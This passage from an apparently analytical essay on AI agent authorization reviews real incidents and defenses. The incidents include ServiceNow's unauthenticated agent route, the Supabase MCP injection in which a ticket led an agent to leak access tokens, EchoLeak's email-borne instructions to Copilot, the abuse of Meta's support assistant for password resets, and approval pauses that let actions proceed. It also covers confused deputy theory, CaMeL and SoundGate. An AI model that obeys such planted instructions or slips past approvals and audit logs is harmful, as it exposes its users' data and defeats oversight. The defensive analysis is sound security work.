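The way these flaws are found and reported probably distorts the record too. According to Coldwater, Darren Shepherd first filed the Kubernetes problem in August 2018 with Rancher, a company that makes software for Kubernetes. Rancher diagnosed it as a fault in how connections were reused and reported it privately to the Kubernetes security team in November. If a flaw in software as widely used as Kubernetes took about three months to reach its security team, flaws in a tool server that one company wrote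 for itself may never reach any public list. That would make separate paths look safer than they are. But researchers and vendors also have a reason to look for unwatched paths in particular, because a clever bypass makes a good conference talk or advertisement.

The evidence about distant checks is somewhat stronger. Watson inspected all 23 wrappers in the toolkit that could run on Unix, including the sound ones, so 16 out of 23 is a real failure rate, though only for one toolkit. The explanation also doesn't depend on the count, because any check that reads a value separately from the system that acts on it will have the same gap unless something keeps the value from changing.

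The cases show that skilled developers fail to add checks to new paths even in code that many people review. We can't infer from them how likely Ana's company is to make the same mistake. The company can learn more by listing every route to its customer records and testing whether each one blocks a request that Ana isn't allowed to make.

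## What happened when AI products had their own path

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for help desks and other internal requests. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni told ServiceNow that anyone who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee through a route ServiceNow had added for AI agents.

### An agent route without the usual login

ServiceNow lets people use its chatbot from other programs, such as Slack, without logging in to ServiceNow. A message from outside therefore has to pass two checks. The first uses a secret to confirm that the message comes from a known application. The second links the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the rest of the conversation runs with that account's permissions.

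When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret for every customer. The linking step accepted an email address as proof of identity. An employee signing in through a browser would have needed the company's single sign-on and usually a second login factor, but the agent connection required neither.

The permission check after the login still worked, but it applied the impersonated employee's permissions to the attacker. The route could also start AI agents, including some that a company had activated but not deployed anywhere. Aaron Costello, who found the flaw for AppOmni, used an example agent that ServiceNow had shipped to all customers. Costello got it to create a new account and make it an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the person in the conversation, so Costello could confirm.

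Outside agents could also start the same work through another ServiceNow interface, which required an existing account. As with the two ways to read a link in XFS, developers had put the check on only one of the two routes.

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent within a week. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes" because a customer could set up a new connection with the same weakness. Costello recommends requiring a second login factor whenever someone links an account, which would add a check to the agent route similar to the one human users go through.

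MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, includes ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of attacks. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, which is a reason to discount its claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. But ServiceNow's score is strong evidence that the flaw was serious.

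### A database role exempt from the rules

Supabase provides databases for app developers. It supports row-level security, which uses rules inside the database to control which rows each user can access.

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent that was exempt from the database's row-level security rules. Willison (2025) quotes its account, in which a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server, which uses a role that skips those rules. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens, and writes the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. The security company Pomerium explains that row-level security couldn't stop this because the agent never used a role that the rules covered.

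Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", and acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are true, but row-level security does not protect a company's data from an agent whose role is exempt from it. Supabase said it knew of no reported leak from a customer's database through MCP, so this too is a demonstrated flaw without confirmed harm.

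The agent skipped a check that would have stopped the attacker who wrote the ticket, since the attacker could not have read the private table through the app. The developer probably could have read it, because developers usually have full access to databases they run. If so, giving the agent the developer's permissions would have changed nothing. The row-level rules would have helped only if the agent had the permissions of someone they restricted, such as a support worker.

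Supabase had tried to make agents ignore planted instructions by surrounding query results with warnings and experimenting with models that detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and Supabase concluded that developers should never connect agents directly to production data. It now recommends restricting its server to a single project and making it read-only by default. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent in the demonstration from writing the tokens into the ticket, but it would not stop an agent from disclosing what it reads in some other way.

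Supabase has a separate MCP server for an app's own users. It goes through the interface the app already uses, and Supabase's 2025 plans described it as a way to reuse existing permissions and row-level rules. Agents acting for those users therefore take the same path as the users themselves.

### Rules that applied only to the AI

Microsoft 365 Copilot already used a shared path when it summarized emails it should not have. It searched with the user's permissions, and the user was allowed to read the emails. The failure was in an extra check for Copilot.

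Companies can configure Copilot not to process files and emails with certain sensitivity labels, even though the user can still open them. Microsoft describes these controls as "specifically designed for Copilot". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work, using a message labelled as confidential about an imaginary Project Bunny. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

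On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was using labelled emails from their Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft acknowledged a "code issue" on 3 February and was rolling out a fix a week later. Office365ITPros ran its test after the fix arrived. It points out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release.

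ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren’t already authorized to see". That is plausible, because the emails were the user's own. But customers encountered this failure in ordinary use, whereas researchers had produced the ServiceNow and Supabase attacks themselves. The confirmed harm is that Copilot processed material that companies had configured it to exclude. Microsoft's account doesn't indicate that the material reached anyone else.

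A shared path could not have prevented this, because any rule that applied equally to people and Copilot would have had to let users, and therefore Copilot, read the users' own drafts. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that, without rules for AI, Copilot and agents process every document the user can access, however sensitive it is. Microsoft might have avoided the fault by putting the Copilot rule inside the mail system's own permission check, much as AWS lets a policy test whether a request came through an agent's server, but the description "code issue" is too vague to show whether that would have worked.

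The rule also has gaps. According to Microsoft, it does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or the contents of files that users upload with a prompt. A policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rule initially covered stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected to finish extending it to other locations in June 2026. Before the extension, the rule no longer covered a labelled file once a user moved it from SharePoint to a laptop.

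Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes a similar weakness in Supabase's own AI assistant. Organizations can choose how much of their data the assistant may share with an outside AI model. For some projects with sensitive health data, Supabase's web page forced this setting off, but the server did not, so a user who contacted the server directly could get around the restriction. The assistant still used that user's permissions, so the checks for people still applied, but those checks had no rule about sending data to an AI provider because people reading their own data don't need one. Anthropic recommends that the server identify which organization owns the project and apply that organization's setting.

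### Files missing from Copilot's log

A system can check access correctly and still fail to record that access, as the dispute over io_uring's audit log showed. Copilot had this problem in 2025.

When an employee opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's audit log records that the employee accessed it. When Copilot reads the file for the employee, the log instead records an interaction with Copilot, which should name the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman explains that the log would omit the file if the user asked Copilot for a summary without a link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to study confidential documents without the log naming them.

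Korman discovered the gap by accident while testing a product for Pistachio, a security training company, which suggests that other users could have triggered it unintentionally. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft had fixed it by August 2025. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which Copilot was asked to summarize a document without linking to it, and the document appeared in the log.

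Microsoft rated the flaw important but told Korman it had no plans to notify customers, so companies may still be relying on incomplete logs from before the fix. Korman does not identify anyone who used the gap to hide a theft, and investigators would struggle to find one because the relevant log entries are missing.

Korman thinks Copilot should have its own type of record, since the employee didn't open the file directly. SharePoint could still write that record whenever Copilot read a file. Asking Copilot for no link changed what was recorded, which suggests that the record depended on the sources Copilot cited in its answer. A record written by SharePoint would not depend on the answer's wording. But Copilot can also find text through its index, so Microsoft would need to record reads there too.

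Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft's audit log also omitted some administrative changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as logged. A company could have no record of who had changed an agent, even if the log showed everything the agent had read.

### Counting the paths in one system

*Governed MCP* tries to count every path from an agent to the system. Its agents run in a sandbox and can affect files, memory or the network only through requests to the operating system's kernel. The July 2026 count covers the functions available inside the sandbox, the registered tools and a set of system calls.

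| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed, in the author's view | Check missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six missing checks affect system calls, including ones that store data and send messages. The author plans to add them. Of the other ten paths, five only return information, such as a list of tools, and five don't touch a protected resource. If none of these ten needs a check, the gate covers 43 of 49 relevant paths, or 88%. The figure would be lower if the list of tools were considered sensitive.

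The count also includes only paths the author knew about. It leaves out flaws in the kernel and the sandbox, and races like those that defeated Watson's wrappers. The author has already had to withdraw one count, which is a good reason to treat the new one with caution.

The gate checks each tool call in six stages. It first looks at the format, the agent's level of trust and how often the agent has made such calls. It then looks for known attack patterns, uses a small language model to assess whether the call is dangerous, and applies a set of fixed policies. If the model is unavailable, the gate blocks every tool call.

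In a test of 101 calls that the author wrote and labelled, the gate stopped 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 dangerous calls. The gate allowed one command that would have hidden every file in a website's folder, because the model misclassified it as ordinary renaming. About a fifth of the dangerous calls got through on paths that already had a check, and adding the six missing checks would not stop them.

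The model is also slow, taking about a third of a second, while the other stages take about 11 millionths of a second in total. The gate can handle fewer than three calls per second as a result, which might be enough for one support agent but not for a large company.

### Approvals that paused only part of the work

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents), including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action. The sixth, CrewAI, offers only a review afterwards.

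Khan tested four expectations: nothing subject to the pause happens while the person decides, a rejected action never happens, resuming work does not repeat an action, and nothing happens after a cancellation or timeout. Khan used small programs without a language model because the tests concerned the framework's behaviour, not the model's. Each program recorded exactly when an action took place, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

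All five frameworks with advance approval could carry out another action from the same step while the first waited for approval. Say Ana's agent plans to issue a $120 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is coming. The framework holds the refund for Ana's approval but sends the email. If Ana then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

A framework's developers could reply that nobody asked them to hold the email. Khan leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug or a design choice, but argues that the features do less than advertised. LangGraph's documentation, for example, refers to pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole run. An operator who relied on that wording gets the same result whether or not the behaviour was intended.

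Other failures would be hard to defend as a matter of interpretation. Some frameworks let an action finish after reporting that it had been cancelled or had timed out. LangGraph could repeat an action when work resumed, though its documentation mentions this. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. One also did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not cancel, which is safer than reporting a stop that hasn't happened.

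How often this matters depends on what the model plans. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. This happened every time the model put such an action in the same step as the approval. It did not happen on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where the models made their changes one at a time. An attacker could cause it by planting instructions that produced the risky plan. Khan also collected 13 public incidents that support the findings about repeated actions and cancellations, so those failures occur outside the laboratory.

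Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every action before it takes effect. It holds all of a run's actions while a person decides, and discards those the person rejects. It recognizes repeated requests when work resumes and refuses new ones after a cancellation. In Ana's case, SoundGate would hold both the email and the refund until a person decided.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had measured across the six frameworks. On the customer-service benchmark, it allowed every legitimate change and added about a millisecond to each. Khan also proved properties of a mathematical model of SoundGate's central logic, then compared the model with the code over 12 million operations and found no differences.

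These results hold only if every action goes through SoundGate. Khan uses the operating system's kernel to enforce this for network traffic, but a malicious tool could still act through shared files or memory unless the company blocked those routes separately. The proof covers how SoundGate decides on the requests it receives, so it can't be used to detect requests that bypass SoundGate.

### What a shared path would have changed

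The ServiceNow flaw is the clearest evidence here for sending agents through the same enforcement layer as people. Human users had to go through a working login, and agents could have been required to use it too. Supabase's row-level rules would have blocked the demonstrated attack only if the agent had also stopped using the role that is exempt from them.

The check for people would have allowed the actions that Copilot's labels and the frameworks' approvals were meant to control. Ana may read her own drafts and email her customers, so a company that relied on her permissions alone would have no basis for stopping an agent from doing either for her. Removing the faulty controls would have made matters worse. Copilot's rule failed in two folders, but without it Copilot could have used labelled emails in every folder.

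The fixes to these agent-specific controls still favour making decisions in few places. Anthropic's suggested fix moves a decision from the web page to the server, and SoundGate moves decisions from six frameworks into one program. Neither fix requires people and agents to follow the same rules.

Ana's company should therefore test whether each route blocks both what Ana isn't allowed to do and what she may do but her agent may not. The first test could have revealed ServiceNow's missing login. To find a gap like the one with labelled emails in Sent Items, the company would need to run the second test in every folder and storage location where the data could be.

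## Whether a shared path stops an agent from being misled

A company can test whether each route refuses the requests it should, but those tests won't show whether an agent will make the right requests. Even a check that covers every path and applies its rules correctly can let a program do damage if someone has led the program to ask for the wrong thing. The confused deputy problem is named after an incident of this kind in the late 1970s.

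### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

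The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

The access check ran and applied its rules correctly. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the customer's authority for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

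Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that file's directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence.

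Tymshare instead added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the customer's authority, so a request for the billing file would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission besides file access. The repair did not obviously extend to all of these, and the changes spread through the system. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

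The repair also depends on the program choosing correctly. A compiler's author can write that choice into the code. But when an agent picks an AWS profile for each command, a language model makes a similar choice, and text the model has read can influence it.

### What an access list leaves out

An access control list (ACL) records who may use each resource, like the list held by Saltzer and Schroeder's guard. Tyler Close argues more generally in *ACLs don't* that such lists can't support correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because information the decision needs gets lost as messages pass between them. For example, Tymshare's operating system recorded the compiler's permissions, but not that a customer had chosen the file.

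Web browsers have the same problem. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that a browser attaches the user's cookies to every request it sends to a site, even if another site's page caused the request. A malicious page can therefore make the browser send the user's mail service a request to delete their email, with valid cookies attached. Waterken calls this ambient authority, because the environment supplies the authority and the program never specifies which authority to use.

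Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Each capability identifies a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler doesn't have to look up file names or choose whose authority to use. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't pass one to the compiler.

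The token naming Ana and her agent keeps some of the information that Tymshare's system lost. A database that receives it can check the permissions of both. But the token doesn't show whether Ana or whoever wrote a ticket chose the record the agent is requesting. Alan Karp's definition of a confused deputy, in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), depends on who chose the resource: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

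Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack either. Suppose a compiler lets customers choose a level of detail from 1 to 5, and a bug makes level 5 overwrite the billing file. A customer who enters 5 supplies no file name or capability, but still determines which file the compiler overwrites with its own authority.

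Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities would prevent all such attacks if programs were restricted in certain ways, but these restrictions would make a programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking where each value came from gave the same protection with fewer restrictions. This matters for agents because nearly everything a language model reads can influence what it does next, whether or not the text names a resource.

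### Android apps that lent out their permissions

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) shows how often ordinary Android developers create confused deputies. Android gives each app its own permissions, but apps can send each other requests, so an app without permission to use the phone's location could ask an app that has it. The study examined 872 apps, of which 16 came with the system, 756 were popular free apps and 100 were popular paid ones. It counted an app as at risk if it held significant permissions and accepted background requests from any other app. Of the 872 apps, 320 (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 system apps.

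An app at risk may have no flaw, so Felt and colleagues searched the system apps for routes from a public request to a protected operation. They built working attacks on five of the apps, using 15 flaws. The Settings app, for example, had a component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message that the user had pressed a button. It accepted that message from any app, so an app with no permissions could operate the switches. The search tool missed some kinds of route, so there were probably more flaws.

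The proposed defense reduces an app's permissions whenever it receives a request from another app. If the receiving app has permissions D and the requester has permissions R, the receiver continues with only those they share:

D after the request = D ∩ R

Here the operating system automatically applies the intersection rule that others later proposed for agents. If one app asks a second, which asks a third, the third keeps only the permissions that all three have. The system handles the request in a separate copy of the receiving app, so the copy the user has open keeps its permissions. On a modified version of Android, this approach blocked all the attacks Felt and colleagues had found.

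They considered capabilities but rejected them because a careless developer could still write an app that used its own capabilities to carry out someone else's request. They had reason to expect carelessness, since only one app in a sample of 50 with public components checked its caller's permissions at runtime to protect a background component.

But some deputies need more authority than the requester. Under the Android rule, Tymshare's compiler would have lost its licence while working for the customer. That would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. The rule can also encourage developers to request more permissions for their apps. The app Beer Cloud identified beers by using a separate barcode scanner app to read the label. Under the rule, Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera, although it never used the camera itself.

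Felt and colleagues deliberately let an app keep its permissions after it receives information it requested from another app, even though a malicious answer might mislead it. They judged such attacks uncommon, and reducing the app's permissions would have broken useful apps. Beer Cloud, for example, had to send the user's location to its server after receiving a result from the scanner, which had no permission to use location. For an AI agent, though, most planted instructions arrive in answers from tools, which include emails, web pages and support tickets.

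### When the agent has more authority than the requester

Meta's support assistant for Instagram had authority that the people talking to it lacked. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that its AI support would be able to reset passwords. Attackers then used the assistant to take over other people's accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force.

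Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker tells the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant sends that address a code, which the attacker can use to reset the password. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, however, Meta says that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path meant the system didn't confirm that the address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product of blame. Either way, the system let someone with no rights over an account choose where to send its password reset code.

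Unlike the ServiceNow and Supabase flaws, the Meta flaw is confirmed to have caused harm. Meta reported in Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it (Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026)). SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number could be lower, because some of those people may have reset their own passwords. Accounts that required a second login factor were safe.

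Ian Goldin, a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared AI support bots to human staff, whom attackers can also persuade or trick. The comparison may hold for many bots, but persuasion matters much less if ordinary code makes the decision. A check that compared the new address with the one on file would have blocked the request however the conversation went. Meta said it would repair this check at the entry point for account recovery before relaunching the assistant.

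The intersection rule is hard to apply to account recovery, because a real owner who is locked out can't log in and so has no permissions to share with the assistant. The system has to establish who the person is before it can decide what they may do. If the owner has also lost access to the old email address, Meta would have to design a check for another form of proof.

Ana's case is simpler because she has already logged in. Suppose a caller persuades her that they are entitled to another customer's details, and she asks the agent for a record outside the 5,000 she is allowed to see. If the agent uses Ana's permissions, the shared check in the database blocks the request even though both she and the agent have been fooled. The request would succeed if the agent used its own service account.

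### Tokens meant for another service

The Model Context Protocol requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids the server from forwarding them. Both rules are meant to prevent a related confusion.

Suppose Ana also uses a scheduling app, which has a token for her calendar. If her company's MCP server accepted any valid token with her name on it, whoever ran the scheduling app could use the calendar token to look up customer records without her consent. The server can prevent this by checking the part of the token that specifies which service it is for.

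Forwarding the user's token causes different problems. If the MCP server sent Ana's token on to the customer database, the database might treat the request as coming directly from the application she had signed in to. Any limits on the MCP server then wouldn't apply, and the log would name the wrong caller. The token might also go unverified because the database and the MCP server each relied on the other to check it. And anyone who took over the MCP server could use the tokens it had collected to access other services.

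The MCP server still needs a database credential. If developers give it a service account, they recreate the problem with the Tymshare compiler, because the server has broad authority of its own and takes record numbers from whoever calls it. Token exchange avoids this because the new token still names Ana.

None of this helps if Ana is allowed to make the request. Every token can be valid, go to the right service and identify the right people while the agent follows someone else's instruction.

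### When the agent has only its user's authority

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked without giving Copilot more access than its user had. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. Its answer could then cause the employee's software to send some of that material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

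Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The attack had to get past several defenses, including a classifier that looked for planted instructions and a filter that removed outside links from answers.

Microsoft's permission check didn't stop Copilot, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. The check did limit the damage, since an attacker couldn't obtain documents that the employee had no access to. But the attacker had no right to any of the company's documents, and the employee's permissions didn't reflect that.

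Ana's permissions would fail in the same way to stop the planted instruction in her ticket to email the customer's history to an outside address. A task grant for that customer would reduce how much data could be stolen, but the agent would still be following a stranger's instruction.

One response is to treat whoever wrote the text an agent reads as another requester. This would extend the Android rule to answers, which Felt and colleagues chose not to do. After reading an outsider's email, Copilot could use only the permissions that the employee and the outsider shared, which would probably not cover any internal documents. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have stopped Copilot from comparing a supplier's email with the company's contract, which is the sort of job people want it to do. FIDES uses labels and hidden variables to try to get similar protection while refusing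 less.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal material, for instance by marking the outside text and telling the model not to follow commands in it. That may help, but it depends on the model complying. A stronger design keeps the outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

### Planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks the assistant to update a to-do list from Julia's latest email, and someone else has sent an email telling it to delete everything. The model that reads the malicious email has no tools, so it cannot delete anything itself.

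CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, develops the idea further. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step depends on untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which returns a value in a fixed format. The planning model never receives that value.

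For Ana's ticket, the program might take these steps:

1. Read the ticket and have the second model extract the customer's question.
2. Look up the record of the customer who opened the ticket.
3. Have the second model draft a reply from the question and the record.
4. Send the reply to the email address in the record.

A planted instruction to email a stranger can't add a fifth step, because the program was complete before either model read the ticket. But the ticket's text can still change the values the program uses. If the program took the reply address from the ticket instead of the record, an attacker could supply a different address, and the interpreter would send the account history there.

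CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy function checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or refuses the call. In Ana's case, a policy could block the agent from sending the history to any address that isn't among its permitted readers.

CaMeL's designers call this attached information "capabilities", but Hardy's capabilities are what let a program use a resource. CaMeL's describe a piece of data so that a policy can determine what may happen to it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue for reserving the word for systems in which a capability is a reference to an object. CaMeL's version is closer to FIDES's labels, and to the tracking of values that Rajani and colleagues found more effective than capabilities alone.

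Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examine separately what CaMeL's two parts, planning in advance and checking the data, contribute. They used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, which pair each of 16 user requests with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's request would never include, so planning in advance should be enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps an attacker needed, so safety depended on checking the data.

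Planning in advance failed unexpectedly when a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With CaMeL's policy checks off, the planning model wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and could carry out any instructions in the file. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore make the agent use any tool. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack that Garby and colleagues tried.

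### The cost in completed tasks

With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried. Without the policies, it completed about twice as many. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed only 29.97% of tasks. It also used 6.09 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with 0.82 million for an agent without defenses. Kairos's developers had measured CaMeL's completion rate at 38.0%. All three groups were promoting their own designs, but their figures are close enough to suggest that CaMeL does reduce task completion.

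Some of the loss comes from fixing the plan before the agent reads anything. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defenses can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. If Ana's customer mentions a charge on a spouse's account, an agent whose fixed plan covers only the customer's account can't look it up.

The policies cause the rest, some of which may be unavoidable. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of another system, TypeGuard, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A user who asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file wants untrusted text to determine where money goes. If a policy always forbids this, the agent can't complete the task, but if the policy always allows it, an attacker who can edit the file can choose the recipient.

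Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that makes such exceptions explicit. Its plan can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, but only before the agent reads the data. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way. The test covered only banking tasks, so Randori might do worse elsewhere.

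They also have a computer-checked proof that data can't leak through Randori's interpreter in ways its labels forbid, unless the plan makes an exception. CaMeL has no such proof, and they found gaps in its tracking. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. This is another case where, as Schneider's result implies, a monitor would have to consider a run that didn't happen. An outsider can't easily exploit the gap, because the model that writes the plan doesn't read the outsider's text.

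CaMeL also has the weakness that it checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. An agent might spend a long time investigating a security alert, then fail at the last step because it never got approval to disconnect a computer. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole plan against rules like this approval requirement before running it. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The check handles loops conservatively and may reject some safe plans.

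Planning in advance is harder when an agent works through a screen, since it can't know what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes branches for situations it might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen while working.

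An attacker still couldn't add new actions, but could influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Policies on data help little here because they can check the recipient of an email, but the position of a click on the screen doesn't show whether it will close a notice or delete a file.

### Whether applications have to be rebuilt

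The usual objection to capabilities is that companies would have to rebuild their applications around them. Hardy partly supports this objection, writing that some systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages, and that "capabilities must be the foundation of the system". Ana's company already has a customer database with 40 access rules and is unlikely to replace it just to add an agent.

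Hardy replies that the new foundation takes up less storage than people expect. Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but their capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. This may reassure someone designing a new system, but it doesn't address the work of converting an old one.

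Waterken's approach is more practical for the web. A site can put a long, unguessable secret in the address of a page or form, so only someone who has received the address can use that page or form. This requires no change to web protocols, and many sites already protect forms this way against forged requests. Each application still has to create and check the secrets, but developers can add them to one sensitive operation at a time.

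*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL adds a policy layer at runtime and doesn't modify the language model, so a company can use it with a model whose inner workings are inaccessible. The company still has to write policies for its tools and label its data. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python because it makes it hard to analyse a plan and guarantee where information can go.

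Ana's company could get much of the benefit by changing only the agent's tools. When Ana assigns a ticket, the ticketing system could create one handle for reading that customer's record and another for replying to the address on file. The agent would have no tool that accepts a customer number or an email address. The database would keep its 40 rules and apply Ana's permissions to each lookup. The harness should store the secrets behind the handles and show the model only labels such as "this customer", because a model that can read a secret might copy it into a reply.

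With these tools, planted text couldn't direct the agent to a different record or recipient. It could still affect what the agent writes to the customer, for example by causing it to falsely promise a refund. If Ana wanted the agent to forward a complaint to an outside repair company, someone would first have to create a handle for that company.

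## Whether permissions set for people are safe in an agent's hands

An agent can do damage even when nobody has tried to mislead it. Ana's company lets her refund up to $500 at a time. It has never set a daily limit, because she issues about ten refunds a day and would ask someone before issuing hundreds. An agent with her permissions that misread a ticket about a billing error could issue 200 refunds of $500 within minutes. The permission check would allow each one, and the company would lose $100,000.

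Ana has permission to read all 5,000 records. Opening them at one a minute would take her more than two working weeks, but an agent with the same permission, making 100 requests a second, would need 50 seconds.

Giving an agent its user's permissions assumes that the agent can safely do whatever the user can safely do. Google's Beyond Zero starts from doubts about that assumption, and AWS rejects it in advice to its customers.

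### Permissions that depend on judgement

AWS tells customers to "assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". It gives the example of a developer whose administrator role allows every operation on S3, including deletion. The developer can have this role because she recognizes production data and understands what deleting it would do. An agent with the same role might delete production data because it mistook the data for temporary files, or because it was trying to save money and wrongly concluded that nobody used the data.

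A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code and list the operations it calls, so a broad permission may be harmless if the program never uses most of it. An agent's code shows which tools it has but not which ones it will use. AWS therefore wants customers to consider how much harm an agent could do outside its intended job, as well as what the job requires. If an agent has permission to delete data, that includes the harm it could do by deleting data, even if nobody expects it to.

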